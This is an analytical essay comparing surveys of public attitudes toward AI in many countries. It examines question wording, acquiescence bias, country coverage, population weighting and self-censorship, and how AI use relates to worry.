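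### Where concern has grown

A year earlier, Pew Research Center asked the question about concern and excitement in 25 countries and published the results in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). A median of 34% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The report's chapter *Concern and excitement about AI* adds that "more excited" was not the most common answer in any country. "Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 countries, so "more concerned" can have come first in at most ten.

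The median for concern was three points higher in 2026, but Pew had added countries in the meantime, which alone can move a median. Changes within a country are better evidence. Comparing the 2026 figures with those New Space Economy gives for 2025, concern rose from 49% to 53% in Australia, from 48% to 52% in Brazil and from 50% to 52% in the United States. With about 1,000 interviews per country each year, chance alone could produce a change of four points, so the rises in Australia and Brazil are plausible but not certain, and the two-point rise in the United States could easily be noise.

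Concern in Italy matched that in the United States in 2025, at 50%, but Italy is not among the four most concerned countries in 2026, so concern there probably didn't rise. It seems about right to say that concern rose in some places.

Older people are still more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI, but АПН reports that recent growth in concern has come from the young, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. In a number of countries, adults under 35 were also the age group most likely to expect job losses. These findings count against the idea that worry about AI is mainly a problem of older people who haven't got used to it.

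### The United States

Americans are the best-studied population on this question. Pew has asked them about concern and excitement every year since 2021, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series (in percent, without those who didn't answer):

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
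| Equally | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

In 2021, about two Americans were mainly concerned about AI for every one who was mainly excited. By 2026, the ratio was almost six to one. The share who were mainly excited had halved, and the share in between had fallen by nearly as many percentage points.

Of the 15-point rise in concern between the first and last columns, 14 points came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and spreading quickly. The share of concerned Americans has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The 2026 margin of error is 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small movements after 2023 may not reflect real change. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, including a short definition of AI, but the results hardly changed the following year.

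The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose seven points between 2024 and 2026, to 71%. General concern about AI barely changed over the same period.

Gallup has also found Americans becoming more negative about AI, in an annual survey with Bentley University that is separate from the World Poll. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Only 9% believe it does more good than harm, and 52% believe it does equal amounts of both. This large rise followed two years of improving attitudes and returned the figure to about its 2023 level of 40%. Pew's series shows no such improvement, but its 2026 results are also close to those from 2023.

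The overall share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good is slightly lower than in 2023, but young adults have gone from being less negative than their elders to more negative. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. People under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so the share among everyone older must have fallen by about five points since 2023, to around 37%.

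Young adults have soured on companies too. In 2025, 30% of them trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. A year later it was 20%, and the share with no trust at all had risen from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, 27% have at least some trust in businesses on this, down from 31%. (This is a different kind of trust from the one in the World Poll, which asked only about accuracy.)

The Bentley survey found more pessimism about jobs than Pew's. In the Bentley survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among the youngest adults, that share rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who expected AI to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Pew's figure was lower, at 71%, even though its survey asked about the next 20 years, possibly because it let people say they were not sure.

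Americans think AI performs worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, from driving a car to giving medical advice, although fewer now say so about several of them. They may still expect employers to replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, or they may expect it to improve.

#### Five surveys, one direction

A single survey can mislead through its wording, so Roser, writing for the website Our World in Data in November, looked for recent surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways. Roser included only surveys that used probability samples and found five. Two were Pew's survey from June and the Bentley survey from May. Quinnipiac University called 1,397 adults in March, and Ipsos questioned 2,545 in October for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. The fifth, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,320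 adults in June and July.

More people were negative than positive in all five. No AI company is named as a partner in any of them, so the doubts about the sponsors of the Microsoft and Google surveys don't apply.

The size of the gap is far less consistent than its direction. In the Quinnipiac survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good, a ratio of less than two to one. That 34% is almost four times the 9% positive share in the Pew and Bentley surveys. Roser explains that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, which leaves fewer on the positive side. So "only 9% of Americans are excited about AI" accurately reports Pew's result, but it doesn't mean that the other 91% see nothing good in AI.

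In the Ipsos survey, 17% of Americans said AI is "extremely bad" for society and 2% said it is "extremely good". Concern outweighs excitement in both parties. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, while about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned.

Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser reasonably takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, but people were asked about a specific frightening possibility, which probably drew more worry than an open question would have. Still, in the 15-country survey that GZERO Media reported in June, many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", and loss of control was among the most common worries, along with job losses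 and misuse.

Gallup's World Poll is in effect a sixth survey showing that concern about AI outweighs enthusiasm among Americans. Their feelings were more negative than positive even though they could report both, which makes the American result unusually secure.

### Where Pew and Gallup conflict

Besides agreeing about the United States, the Pew and Gallup polls both find the most worry in rich Western countries. In both, people are less hopeful about what AI will do to their country than their general feelings about AI might suggest. If АПН's longer list is right, both polls also find that Israel, Nigeria and Bangladesh lean positive.

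The two polls conflict over most of the other countries that both surveyed. In Canada, half of adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited, but Canada is one of the 34 countries where Gallup found more positive feelings than negative ones. The same is true of Brazil, where 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

The Gallup and Pew polls differ most strikingly on Singapore. Its positive share in Gallup's poll was 89%, almost the highest of all, but it isn't among the five countries where Pew found more excitement than concern. The polls asked different questions, and a Singaporean can be curious about AI and still be more concerned than excited. But the choice of countries can't explain the different results for Singapore, Canada or Brazil, because both polls included them.

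## Whether the wording of the question decides the answer

Canada and Brazil lean positive in Gallup's poll but toward concern in Pew's, even though the two organizations interviewed people there within months of each other. The wording of the questions is an obvious possible explanation, since Gallup asked about each feeling separately, while Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement.

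The two questions also differ in subject. Pew asks about a trend, namely how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, as Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows. Gallup asked about AI itself, after giving examples such as writing text and answering questions. Someone can like ChatGPT and still dislike the spread of chatbots to apps and customer service lines.

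The strength of the words also matters. "Concerned" is a mild word and "excited" a strong one, so a contented user with a few reservations may well be counted as concerned in Pew's survey. In Gallup's poll, it is easier to be counted as positive, because a little curiosity is enough. A YouGov survey in 17 markets gives a sense of how much one word can change the result. It asked how people felt about AI's growing role over the next decade, apparently letting them pick only one word. "Optimistic" drew 16% and "excited" only 7%.

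### One hundred people, two headlines

Imagine 100 people who answer both Gallup's and Pew's questions honestly. The numbers are invented.

| What they feel | People | Answer to Gallup | Answer to Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only positive feelings | 20 | Positive | More excited |
| Only negative feelings | 15 | Negative | More concerned |
| Both, leaning to concern | 25 | Positive and negative | More concerned |
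| Both, leaning to excitement | 5 | Positive and negative | More excited |
| Both, leaning to neither | 25 | Positive and negative | Equally |
| Neither | 10 | Neither | Equally, or no answer |

Gallup would report that 75 people have positive feelings (20 + 55) and 70 have negative ones (15 + 55). Pew would report that 40 are more concerned than excited (15 + 25) and 25 are more excited than concerned (20 + 5). A headline that people feel more positive than negative about AI and a headline that concern outweighs excitement would both be true of the same 100 people.

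In Gallup's format, the 55 people with mixed feelings count toward neither side, which leaves a positive lead of 20 − 15 = 5. Pew's format also counts the 30 of them who lean toward one side. Of those, 25 lean toward concern and 5 toward excitement, which turns the lead into a deficit of 15. For the headlines to conflict like this, many people must have mixed feelings and lean heavily to one side. If the 30 had split evenly, Pew would have found 35 excited and 30 concerned, and the two polls would have agreed.

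Google's survey had no middle answer, so another 35 people would have had to choose between excited and concerned. The result could have been anything from 25 excited and 75 concerned to 60 excited and 40 concerned.

People like the 25 who lean to concern do exist. In Canada, 64% of aware adults told Gallup they were worried, and the positive share was higher still, so fewer than 36% had no positive feeling about AI. But 50% of Canadians told Pew they were more concerned than excited. If both polls describe the same population, more than 14% of Canadians feel something good about AI and are still more concerned than excited. (Chance could take several points off that figure, and Gallup left out people who had never heard of AI.)

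### One country, six questions

The United States allows a better comparison because many organizations have asked Americans about AI in different ways. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), published in July, reports on a survey of 1,690 adults that asked about good and bad feelings separately. In it, 61% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, and 48% agreed that they were excited about the possibilities it brings to their lives. In Pew's June survey, only 9% were more excited than concerned. Together, these results suggest that about four in ten Americans are excited about something AI offers, but not more excited than concerned.

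| US survey | Format | Positive (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Weigh excitement and concern, with a middle answer | 9 | 52 |
| Gallup and Bentley University | Weigh good and harm, with a middle answer | 9 | 39 |
| Google and Ipsos | Weigh excitement and concern, no middle answer | 33 | about 66 |
| Quinnipiac, cited by Roser | Weigh good and harm | 34 | 55 |
| Verasight | Agree or disagree with separate statements | 48 | 61 |
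| Gallup World Poll | Yes or no to separate feelings | below the negative share | at least 74 |

In the United States, the positive share ranges from 9% to 48% depending on the question, and may be higher still in the World Poll. The negative share varies almost as widely in percentage points. Wording has a large effect on how big the gap looks, but negative answers outnumber positive ones on every question.

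The surveys also differ in date, sample and exact subject, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. A clean experiment would give half of a single random sample Gallup's questions and the other half Pew's, then compare the answers. Gallup's 48 test interviews couldn't provide that comparison, but they did produce one point in favor of the question Gallup dropped. Lau and Nugroho write that "hopeful or worried" drew more substantive and thoughtful responses than other general questions about AI, even though people objected to having to choose.

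Answers to a balance question don't always lean toward worry. In 2019, the World Risk Poll, the Lloyd's Register Foundation study that runs inside Gallup's World Poll, asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 41% said it would mostly help and 30% said it would mostly harm. The poll took place three years before ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of opinion today. But on the more recent Ipsos question, which asks people to weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks, 59% favored the benefits. People seem to be more favorable when they weigh AI's effects than when they weigh their own excitement against their concern.

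### How many people feel both

A third reading of the evidence is that most people feel both positive and negative about AI, so it may be a mistake to ask which way the world leans. Ipsos comes close to this reading in its 2026 AI Monitor, where it writes that "in many cases" the same people are excited and nervous about AI.

Survey totals put a lower limit on how many people feel both. In the 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, where 68% were optimistic and 61% were worried, that limit was 29%. In general:

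people who feel both ≥ positive share + negative share − 100

For the worry figures that Antipov reports from Gallup's poll, the formula gives minimums of 34% for the Netherlands (67 + 67 − 100), 28% for Canada and 26% for the United Kingdom.

These results assume that worry counts as a negative feeling, so the negative share is at least as large as the worried share. They also assume that both shares describe the same group, aware adults, and that Gallup's published figures are exact. Rounding could lower each result by about a point. There is no other uncertainty about the people Gallup interviewed. Estimates for the whole country also have a margin of sampling error of about 3 points, based on the roughly 1,000 interviews that Begeek reports, or slightly more after weighting. It is therefore fairly safe to say that at least three in ten aware Dutch adults have mixed feelings.

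The real overlap is probably well above 34%. It would be that low only if everyone had at least one feeling about AI, nobody had a negative feeling without also being worried, and the positive share was barely larger than the negative share. The calculation isn't useful for the United States, because its positive share is known only to be smaller than its negative share.

It is tempting to put Gallup's two medians, 72% and 41%, into the formula and conclude that at least 13% of people in a typical country feel both. That would be a mistake, because the two medians can come from different countries. Suppose there were only three:

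| | Positive share | Negative share | Minimum who feel both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Country B | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Country C | 90% | 41% | 31% |

The medians here are also 72% and 41%, yet in two of the three countries there may be nobody with mixed feelings.

None of this proves that *most* people feel both. The Melbourne and KPMG totals are consistent with any overlap from 29% to 61%. In Ipsos's totals, about half of people are excited and about half are nervous, so the overlap could be close to zero. Ipsos can see how each person answered, so it knows more than the totals show, but it says only that people feel both "in many cases", which is a weaker claim than "most".

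Balance questions give another estimate of how many people have mixed feelings. Pew's median for "equally concerned and excited" was 41%, and in Google's survey almost two thirds chose one of the two mixed answers. Pew's figure probably understates mixed feelings, because someone who is more concerned than excited may still be a little excited. In the imagined group, 55 people had mixed feelings, but only 25 of them chose "equally".

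On the other hand, a middle answer also suits people who have no real opinion, and there may be many of them. According to Melbourne Business School, about half of the people in the 47-country survey didn't feel they understood AI or when and how it is used. In some countries, a majority probably have mixed feelings. It is plausible that most people in the world do, but these surveys don't establish it.

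### Whether curiosity is approval

Counting curiosity, the most common feeling in Gallup's poll, as positive makes some sense. Psychologists often treat interest as a pleasant emotion because it draws people toward something.

But older polls show that curiosity can be widespread in a country that is mostly negative about AI. *Public Opinion on AI Divided* (2024), from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, describes Public First polls in the United States and the United Kingdom in which curiosity was the most common emotion, at 39%, just ahead of worry at 37%. A year earlier, the figures were 42% and 32%. Pew's surveys of Americans in 2023 and 2024 found about five people mainly concerned about AI for every one mainly excited.

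YouGov's results have the same problem in reverse. The most common answer was "cautious", at 22%, followed by "concerned", at 17%. If caution counts as negative, the negative answers lead the positive ones by 39% to 23%. If it counts as neutral, the positive answers lead by 23% to 17%. In Singapore, where 89% of aware adults reported a positive feeling to Gallup, 27% told YouGov they were cautious. A person might well be curious, cautious and quite happy to use AI, and whether they count as positive depends on who classifies the words.

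The 34 countries that lean positive might not all do so if curiosity were left out. Each country's positive share would fall by the percentage of people whose only positive feeling was curiosity. In the group of 100, where the positive lead was 5, six such people would be enough to reverse the result. In a country with a positive share of 72% and a negative share of 41%, it would take 32% of people, or almost half of everyone with a positive feeling, which is possible but seems unlikely.

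The six Western countries in the "Worried West" that lean positive could change sides more easily. China, Singapore and Kenya had the three highest positive shares, and Kenya's was 87%, so the Dutch share was at most 87%. At least 67% of aware adults in the Netherlands had a negative feeling, so the positive lead there was at most 20 points. The same reasoning gives a maximum lead of 23 points in Canada, 24 in the United Kingdom, 26 in New Zealand, 27 in Ireland and 30 in Malta. The actual leads may have been far smaller. If all six countries changed sides and no others did, the number of countries leaning positive would fall from 34 to 28.

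Gallup's questions about expectations provide a rough check on the positive result, because curiosity doesn't directly affect the answers. Gil and Chalfant report that optimists about AI's effect on their country outnumbered pessimists in 29 countries, and that majorities in 25 expected AI to improve their daily lives. Because these questions differ from the one about feelings, neither number can replace the total of 34. They do make it unlikely that curiosity alone produced the positive result in most of these countries, but the total could easily be several countries too high.

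### Weak and strong feelings

Gallup's yes/no questions don't measure how strong a feeling is. Someone who is mildly curious about AI and terrified of it counts once toward the positive share and once toward the negative share, and so does someone who is delighted with it and slightly uneasy.

A yes/no question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. In Verasight's survey, 61% agreed that they felt anxious, but only about a third of them agreed strongly. If negative feelings tend to be stronger than positive ones, counting yeses makes a country look happier about AI than it is. This seems to be true in the United States, where strong feelings about AI are mostly negative, as Roser concludes.

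It is less clear that this holds elsewhere. In the 21 countries Google surveyed, people who were only concerned and people who were only excited were almost equally common. Those answers measure whether people had mixed feelings more than how strong the feelings were, but they give no sign of an imbalance as large as the American one.

A balance question takes strength into account, since people can let one serious fear outweigh several small pleasures. But the answer shows only which side was stronger, so the Indian woman who was 70% hopeful would count the same as someone who was 51% hopeful. A scale for each feeling, for example from "not at all" to "very", would keep both kinds of information but make the interview longer.

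### Whether some people say yes more readily

Yes/no questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, out of politeness or because it takes less effort than thinking the question through. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an American experiment on this effect. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a comparable group, 57% agreed with the opposite statement.

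Researchers have usually found more acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, among people with less education. They have also tended to find more of it in collectivist societies, which emphasize group harmony, than in individualist ones such as the Netherlands or the United States. Some of the enthusiasm Gallup found in Africa and Asia could therefore be acquiescence.

But people with this habit would say yes to "worried" as well as to "happy". Suppose that 60% of people in a country really have a positive feeling and 40% a negative one, and that a quarter of the people without each feeling say yes anyway. The positive share rises to 70% and the negative share to 55%, so the lead shrinks from 20 points to 15. More generally, if the same fraction *y* of those without each feeling say yes, the lead is multiplied by (1 − *y*), which makes it smaller but can't reverse it.

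Yes-saying could create a false lead if it raised one share more than the other, which can happen when the list has more feelings of one kind. In a hypothetical country, half of people have a positive feeling, half have a negative one, and people wrongly say yes to one question in ten. With four pleasant feelings and two unpleasant ones on the list, the positive share would come out at about 67% and the negative share at just under 60%, a false lead of almost 8 points. People may also find it more polite to report pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones, especially about a technology that an interviewer seems to take seriously.

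The best check is a question that can't be answered with a yes. In Google's survey, where people weighed excitement against concern, Nigerians and Indians were at least twice as likely as Americans to lean toward excitement. Nigeria was also one of the few countries that leaned toward excitement in Pew's survey, according to АПН. So a habit of saying yes doesn't explain why Nigerians look more enthusiastic than Americans, though it may have raised the share of Nigerians who gave positive answers in Gallup's poll.

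Gallup's exceptions don't fit the acquiescence theory especially well either. Egypt and Palestine lean negative, while the Netherlands, Canada and Ireland, where acquiescence should be relatively weak, lean positive. Americans in Verasight's survey were also willing to disagree with the statements they were given. In that survey, 59% disagreed that AI is having a positive impact on society, and 55% disagreed that they trust AI tools to be accurate.

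Acquiescence is a bigger problem for the claim that most people have mixed feelings, because anyone who says yes to everything counts as having them. The averages from Ipsos and from Melbourne and KPMG cover many countries where the habit may be common, so they could overstate how many people have mixed feelings. The Dutch, Canadian and British minimums are less affected, because people in those countries are less likely to agree out of politeness.

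## Whether the countries and people counted can stand for the world

Even with perfect wording, Gallup's figure of 34 out of 37 countries would cover only about a quarter of the countries in its plan, and only the people there who had heard of AI. The figure also counts every country equally, whatever its size.

### Two lists of 37 countries

Gallup and Pew both published results for 37 countries, but this is a coincidence, and their lists differ a lot. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) lists all 36 countries outside the United States that Pew surveyed in spring. Adding the United States gives 37, and these are very probably the countries in Pew's AI report. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) mentions Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem when reporting the AI results, and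 all of them are on Pew's list.

Press coverage of Gallup's release names 20 of its countries. Twelve of these are also on Pew's list:

| | Gallup: more people with | Pew: more people mainly |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Negative feelings | Concerned |
| Palestine | Negative feelings | Concerned, or a tie |
| Israel, Nigeria, Bangladesh | Positive feelings | Excited |
| Brazil, Canada | Positive feelings | Concerned |
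| Colombia, Kenya, Netherlands, Singapore, United Kingdom | Positive feelings | Concerned, or a tie |

The Pew column relies on АПН's list of five countries where more people were excited than concerned. The two polls may not cover quite the same population in Palestine, since Wike and colleagues note that Pew could not survey in Gaza.

The polls lean the same way in five of the twelve countries and differ in seven. Gallup found a positive lean in ten of the twelve (83%) and Pew in three (25%), compared with 92% and 14% on their full lists. Comparing the same countries therefore narrows the gap from 78 percentage points to 58, so most of the conflict remains unexplained. This comparison rests on only twelve countries, but the true overlap could be as large as 29, because up to 17 more of Gallup's countries might also be on Pew's list.

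According to the Economics Observatory, concern outweighed excitement in every country in Pew's 2025 survey except Israel and South Korea. That is 23 of 25 countries, or 92%, the same percentage in which Gallup found the opposite. Any doubt about whether Gallup's 37 countries represent the world also applies to Pew's 25.

### The missing countries

Gallup's first release leaves out India, Australia, Malaysia, Germany and France. If all five leaned negative, the count would become 34 out of 42, or 81%.

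The countries not counted probably won't all lean negative. In Google's survey, only 34% of Canadians leaned toward excitement, yet Canada leans positive in Gallup's poll. The share in Google's survey was higher in Germany and Australia, at 47% each, and in France, at 43%. India seems even more likely to lean positive, since 69% of Indians leaned toward excitement in Google's survey. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) also reports that only 19% of Indians told Pew they were more concerned than excited, compared with half of Americans.

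The other countries still to come matter more than these five. If Gallup reaches 140, it will add 103 countries to the first 37. Those 37 aren't a random draw from the 140 (they may be the ones where Gallup finished interviewing first), so there is no margin of error for the finding that 34 of them lean positive. A majority of 140 is 71, so at least 37 of the remaining 103 would also have to lean positive for most countries to do so. It would be surprising if they didn't, after such a one-sided start. It is much harder to guess whether the final proportion will be near 92%.

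Gallup doesn't appear to have published AI results for any more countries by early December 2026. However, its later *State of the World's Emotional Health Report* (2026), which covers social media use and emotional wellbeing, draws on this year's World Poll interviews from 97 countries. The AI questions are part of the same poll, so Gallup may already have answers from many countries missing from its September release.

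### Why Malta counts as much as China

China has roughly 2,500 times as many people as Malta, but each counts as one country in Gallup's 34. A count of countries can show how many governments face a public that is mostly wary of AI, but it can't show how most people feel.

For that, Gallup would need to weight by population. It would multiply each country's positive share by the number of aware adults there, add up the results, and divide by the total number of aware adults:

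world positive share = Σ (adults × awareness × positive share) ÷ Σ (adults × awareness)

Gallup has all of these figures for the 37 countries, although a true world figure would also need the missing ones, above all India.

The effect of weighting can be large. Seven countries have published figures for the share of aware adults who expect AI to help their country: China (93%), Vietnam (91%), Singapore (77%), Nigeria (68%), the United States (36%), Egypt (35%) and Bangladesh (34%). Their median is 68% and their simple average is 62%. Weighted by total population, the average rises to about 75%, because almost 60% of the people in these seven countries live in China. Without China, it falls to about 49%. (Weighting by aware adults instead would probably shift these figures by a few points.)

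Weighting the countries by population would probably strengthen the case that the world leans positive about AI, but the result would depend heavily on what people in China told interviewers.

### People who have never heard of AI

In Malawi, only 12% of adults had heard of AI, so at most 12% could have a positive feeling about it. In Singapore, 96% had heard of AI, and 89% of those reported a positive feeling, which is about 85% of all adults.

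Malawi is an extreme case, but awareness also matters in Colombia and Ecuador, where 57% of adults had heard of AI. Neither country was among the top three for positive feelings, so the share of those adults who felt positive can't have been higher than Kenya's 87%. At most about half of all adults in either country, then, had heard of AI and felt positive about it (0.57 × 87% = 49.6%). It would be wrong to say that most adults in Malawi feel good about AI, and doubtful to say so of Colombia and Ecuador.

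The filter doesn't change which feeling is more common, because it shrinks both shares by the same factor. Suppose 70% of aware Malawians had a positive feeling and 40% a negative one. Among all adults, the shares would be 8.4% and 4.8%. The positive share would still be larger, but its lead would fall from 30 points to 3.6.

A bigger problem is that people who have heard of AI may be unusual. In Malawi they are probably richer, better educated and more urban than their neighbours, who may not feel the same once they hear about AI. Malawi's place among the 34 countries could therefore change as more people hear of AI, even if nobody changes their mind.

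Pew largely avoids this problem by leaving out the poorest countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, every country in its spring survey is in the World Bank's high-income or middle-income groups. Pew's respondents are therefore better informed on average, but the survey excludes people whom Gallup tries to count.

### How narrow the leads could be

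People with mixed feelings count on both sides, so they don't change a lead. Its margin of error therefore depends on how many people had only positive feelings and how many had only negative ones.

Suppose that 1,000 aware adults answer, 70% with a positive feeling, 67% with a negative one and 45% with both. Then 25% had only positive feelings (70 − 45) and 22% had only negative ones (67 − 45), a lead of 3 points. For a simple random sample, the margin at 95% confidence is:

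1.96 × √((0.25 + 0.22 − 0.03²) / 1,000) ≈ 4.2 points

The true lead could then be anywhere from about −1 to +7, so this country might really lean negative.

The more people have both positive and negative feelings, the smaller this margin gets. If the shares stayed at 70% and 67% but the overlap were as small as possible (37%), the margin would be 4.9 points. If everyone with a negative feeling also had a positive one, the margin would be only 1.1 points, and a 3-point lead would be fairly secure. Gallup could calculate the margin for each country from its respondents' answers, but outsiders can't calculate it from the two shares alone.

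In Malawi, where about 120 people answered, the margin of error on a single percentage was near 9 points. With the same pattern of answers as in the example, the margin on the lead would be about 12 points. Both figures ignore the sample design. If interviewing neighbours and weighting the answers doubled the variance, a plausible but invented figure, the margins would rise to about 13 and 17 points. A modest positive lead in Malawi's sample would therefore be very weak evidence of a lead in its population.

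It is hard to say which of the 34 leads are that narrow. The most likely are those in the six "Worried West" countries that lean positive. The largest possible lead in these countries ranges from 20 to 30 points, and any of the six leads might be only 1 or 2 points.

Some of these leads are probably real, but one or two could easily have gone the other way. If all seven countries in the group, including the United States, were really evenly split, each would have about an even chance of coming out positive, and six or more would do so only once in 16 tries.

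The other 28 countries may not all have comfortable leads either. The median positive and negative shares that Antipov reports are 31 points apart, but they guarantee a lead of that size in only one country, because the countries with high positive shares needn't be the ones with low negative shares. The two groups probably overlap a lot, but Gallup would have to publish each country's lead to confirm that.

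### Phone calls, home visits and online surveys

Gallup interviews people by phone in rich Western countries but at home in most others, and people may be more polite about AI in person than by phone. If so, part of the difference in worry between the West and other countries comes from how Gallup interviewed people.

Differences in interview method can't explain the whole pattern. Two of the three countries that lean negative, Egypt and Palestine, are in a region where Gallup mostly visits people at home, while six of the seven Western countries lean positive. Home visits might still have exaggerated how much more positive people are in, say, Kenya than in Canada.

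Gallup interviews Americans by phone, while Pew Research Center surveyed 3,377 Americans online and 130 by phone in March. People tend to give more agreeable answers to a person than to a screen, so Gallup's method should make Americans seem slightly more positive about AI, yet they still leaned negative in its poll.

Fieldwork quality probably doesn't explain the conflict between the polls, because Gallup is one of three companies that directed Pew's interviews abroad. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a spring survey in Israel, the West Bank and East Jerusalem says that Gallup directed face-to-face interviews there. If the AI questions were part of the same round, Gallup's field staff helped produce both the optimistic Israeli result in its own poll and the one in Pew's.

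Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Wike and colleagues note that Pew has changed how it interviews people in Australia, Hungary, Italy and Poland over the years. If Pew changed its method in Australia between 2025 and 2026, that could account for some of the apparent rise in concern among Australians.

### Whether people in China answer freely

China had the highest share of positive feelings about AI in Gallup's poll, at 90%, and 93% of adults there who were aware of AI expected it to help the country. The Chinese government treats AI as a national priority, so some people may hear the question about helping the country as a test of loyalty.

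Researchers have studied this kind of caution with list experiments. People in one group see a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A comparable group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has revealed their own answer to it.

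Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found gaps of about 25 points on several measures of support for the regime. Their survey was online, so people can be cautious even without an interviewer.

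AI is a much safer subject than the Communist Party, so 25 points is probably too large a correction. Even that correction would leave 68% expecting AI to help China, down from 93%, which is the same as in Nigeria and nearly twice the American figure. The share with positive feelings would fall from 90% to 65%, below Gallup's median. People might also hide their worries, which would further reduce the lead of positive feelings over negative ones.

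None of this matters much for a count of countries, which becomes 33 out of 36 without China and 32 out of 35 without China and Vietnam. The effect is much larger when results are weighted by population. In the seven-country example, taking 25 points off China's figure alone would lower the weighted average from about 75% to 60%.

In Egypt, where criticizing the government is also risky, more people reported negative feelings about AI than positive ones, and only 35% expected it to help the country. Restricted speech therefore doesn't always produce favorable answers. People may speak more freely about AI where the state has staked less of its prestige on it.

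### What random sampling solves

Gallup can answer some of these doubts well. It asks essentially the same questions everywhere, and its random samples include people without internet access, whom the online surveys missed. Its approach is clearly better for comparing Nigeria with Canada.

Random sampling makes the people interviewed representative only of their own country. It can't make up for missing countries, and it doesn't ensure that a question means the same thing in every language. Lau and Nugroho say comparable data on AI is "inherently difficult" to collect in so many countries, and describe the 2026 poll as the first real test of the questions on a global scale.

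Gallup held its test interviews in four countries, none of them in East Asia, Southeast Asia or the Arab world. It later found two of its three highest positive shares and two of its three negative countries in those regions. Translators can use a mild word or a strong one for "worried", and a larger sample wouldn't correct a poor choice.

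## Whether using AI reduces worry, and why rich Western countries worry most

In the seven countries of Gallup's "Worried West", an average of 29% of adults use AI every day, compared with 17% in the other thirty. All seven are also among the eight countries where worry about AI is most common. But in the United States and Canada, daily users worry less than other people do, so the pattern across countries doesn't show that using AI makes people worry.

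Antipov gives these figures by how often people use AI:

| Percentage of aware adults | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, United States | 68 | 80 | 74 |
| Worried, Canada | 54 | 72 | 69 |
| Trust AI's accuracy "completely" or "a lot", United States | 45 | 26 (weekly), 15 (more rarely) | 8 |

The 6-point gap between Americans who use AI daily and those who have never used it could be due to chance. About 230 of the roughly 1,000 Americans in the sample use AI daily. If each of the other two groups had around 300 people, chance could produce a gap of 7 or 8 points between any two groups. The gap between daily and less frequent users is larger than that in both countries.

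### The people who never use AI

Worry is highest among people who use AI occasionally. If familiarity simply made people calmer, it would be highest among those who had never used it. The gap between the two groups is small enough to be chance (6 points in the United States and 3 in Canada), but there is no sign that occasional use reduces worry.

Some occasional users have probably tried AI and been disappointed. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a woman named Bloch who tried AI for legal research and found that even tools built for legal work made things up. She now worries that careless lawyers will cite false cases. An experience like hers could easily lead someone to use AI less.

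Nonusers are a more mixed group. Some avoid AI because it alarms them, while others hardly think about it and so have little reason to worry. Nonusers also tend to know less about AI, so their answers may be less reliable.

As familiarity would predict, the share of Americans who strongly trust AI's accuracy rises from 8% among those who have never used it to 45% among daily users. But 68% of daily users are worried about AI, so at least 13% of them must both strongly trust its accuracy and worry about it. The two views are compatible because an AI that gives correct answers is a greater threat to someone's job than one that doesn't.

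### How both patterns can hold

Daily users can be less worried than other people in their country even where almost everyone is worried. If every American who is aware of AI used it daily and felt as today's daily users do, 68% would still be worried, about the same as in the Netherlands, the second most worried country. In Canada the figure would be 54%, well above the median for all 37 countries, which is at most 41%. So whatever makes Americans and Canadians worry also affects their daily users.

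High use doesn't generally go with worry across countries, either. Gault reports that positive feelings tend to rise with a country's level of AI adoption, and Singapore, Israel and China all have more daily users than the United States. Even among the three Western countries with published figures for both, more use goes with less worry:

| | Use AI daily | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 74% |
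| Canada | 29% | 64% |
| Malta | 31% | 57% |

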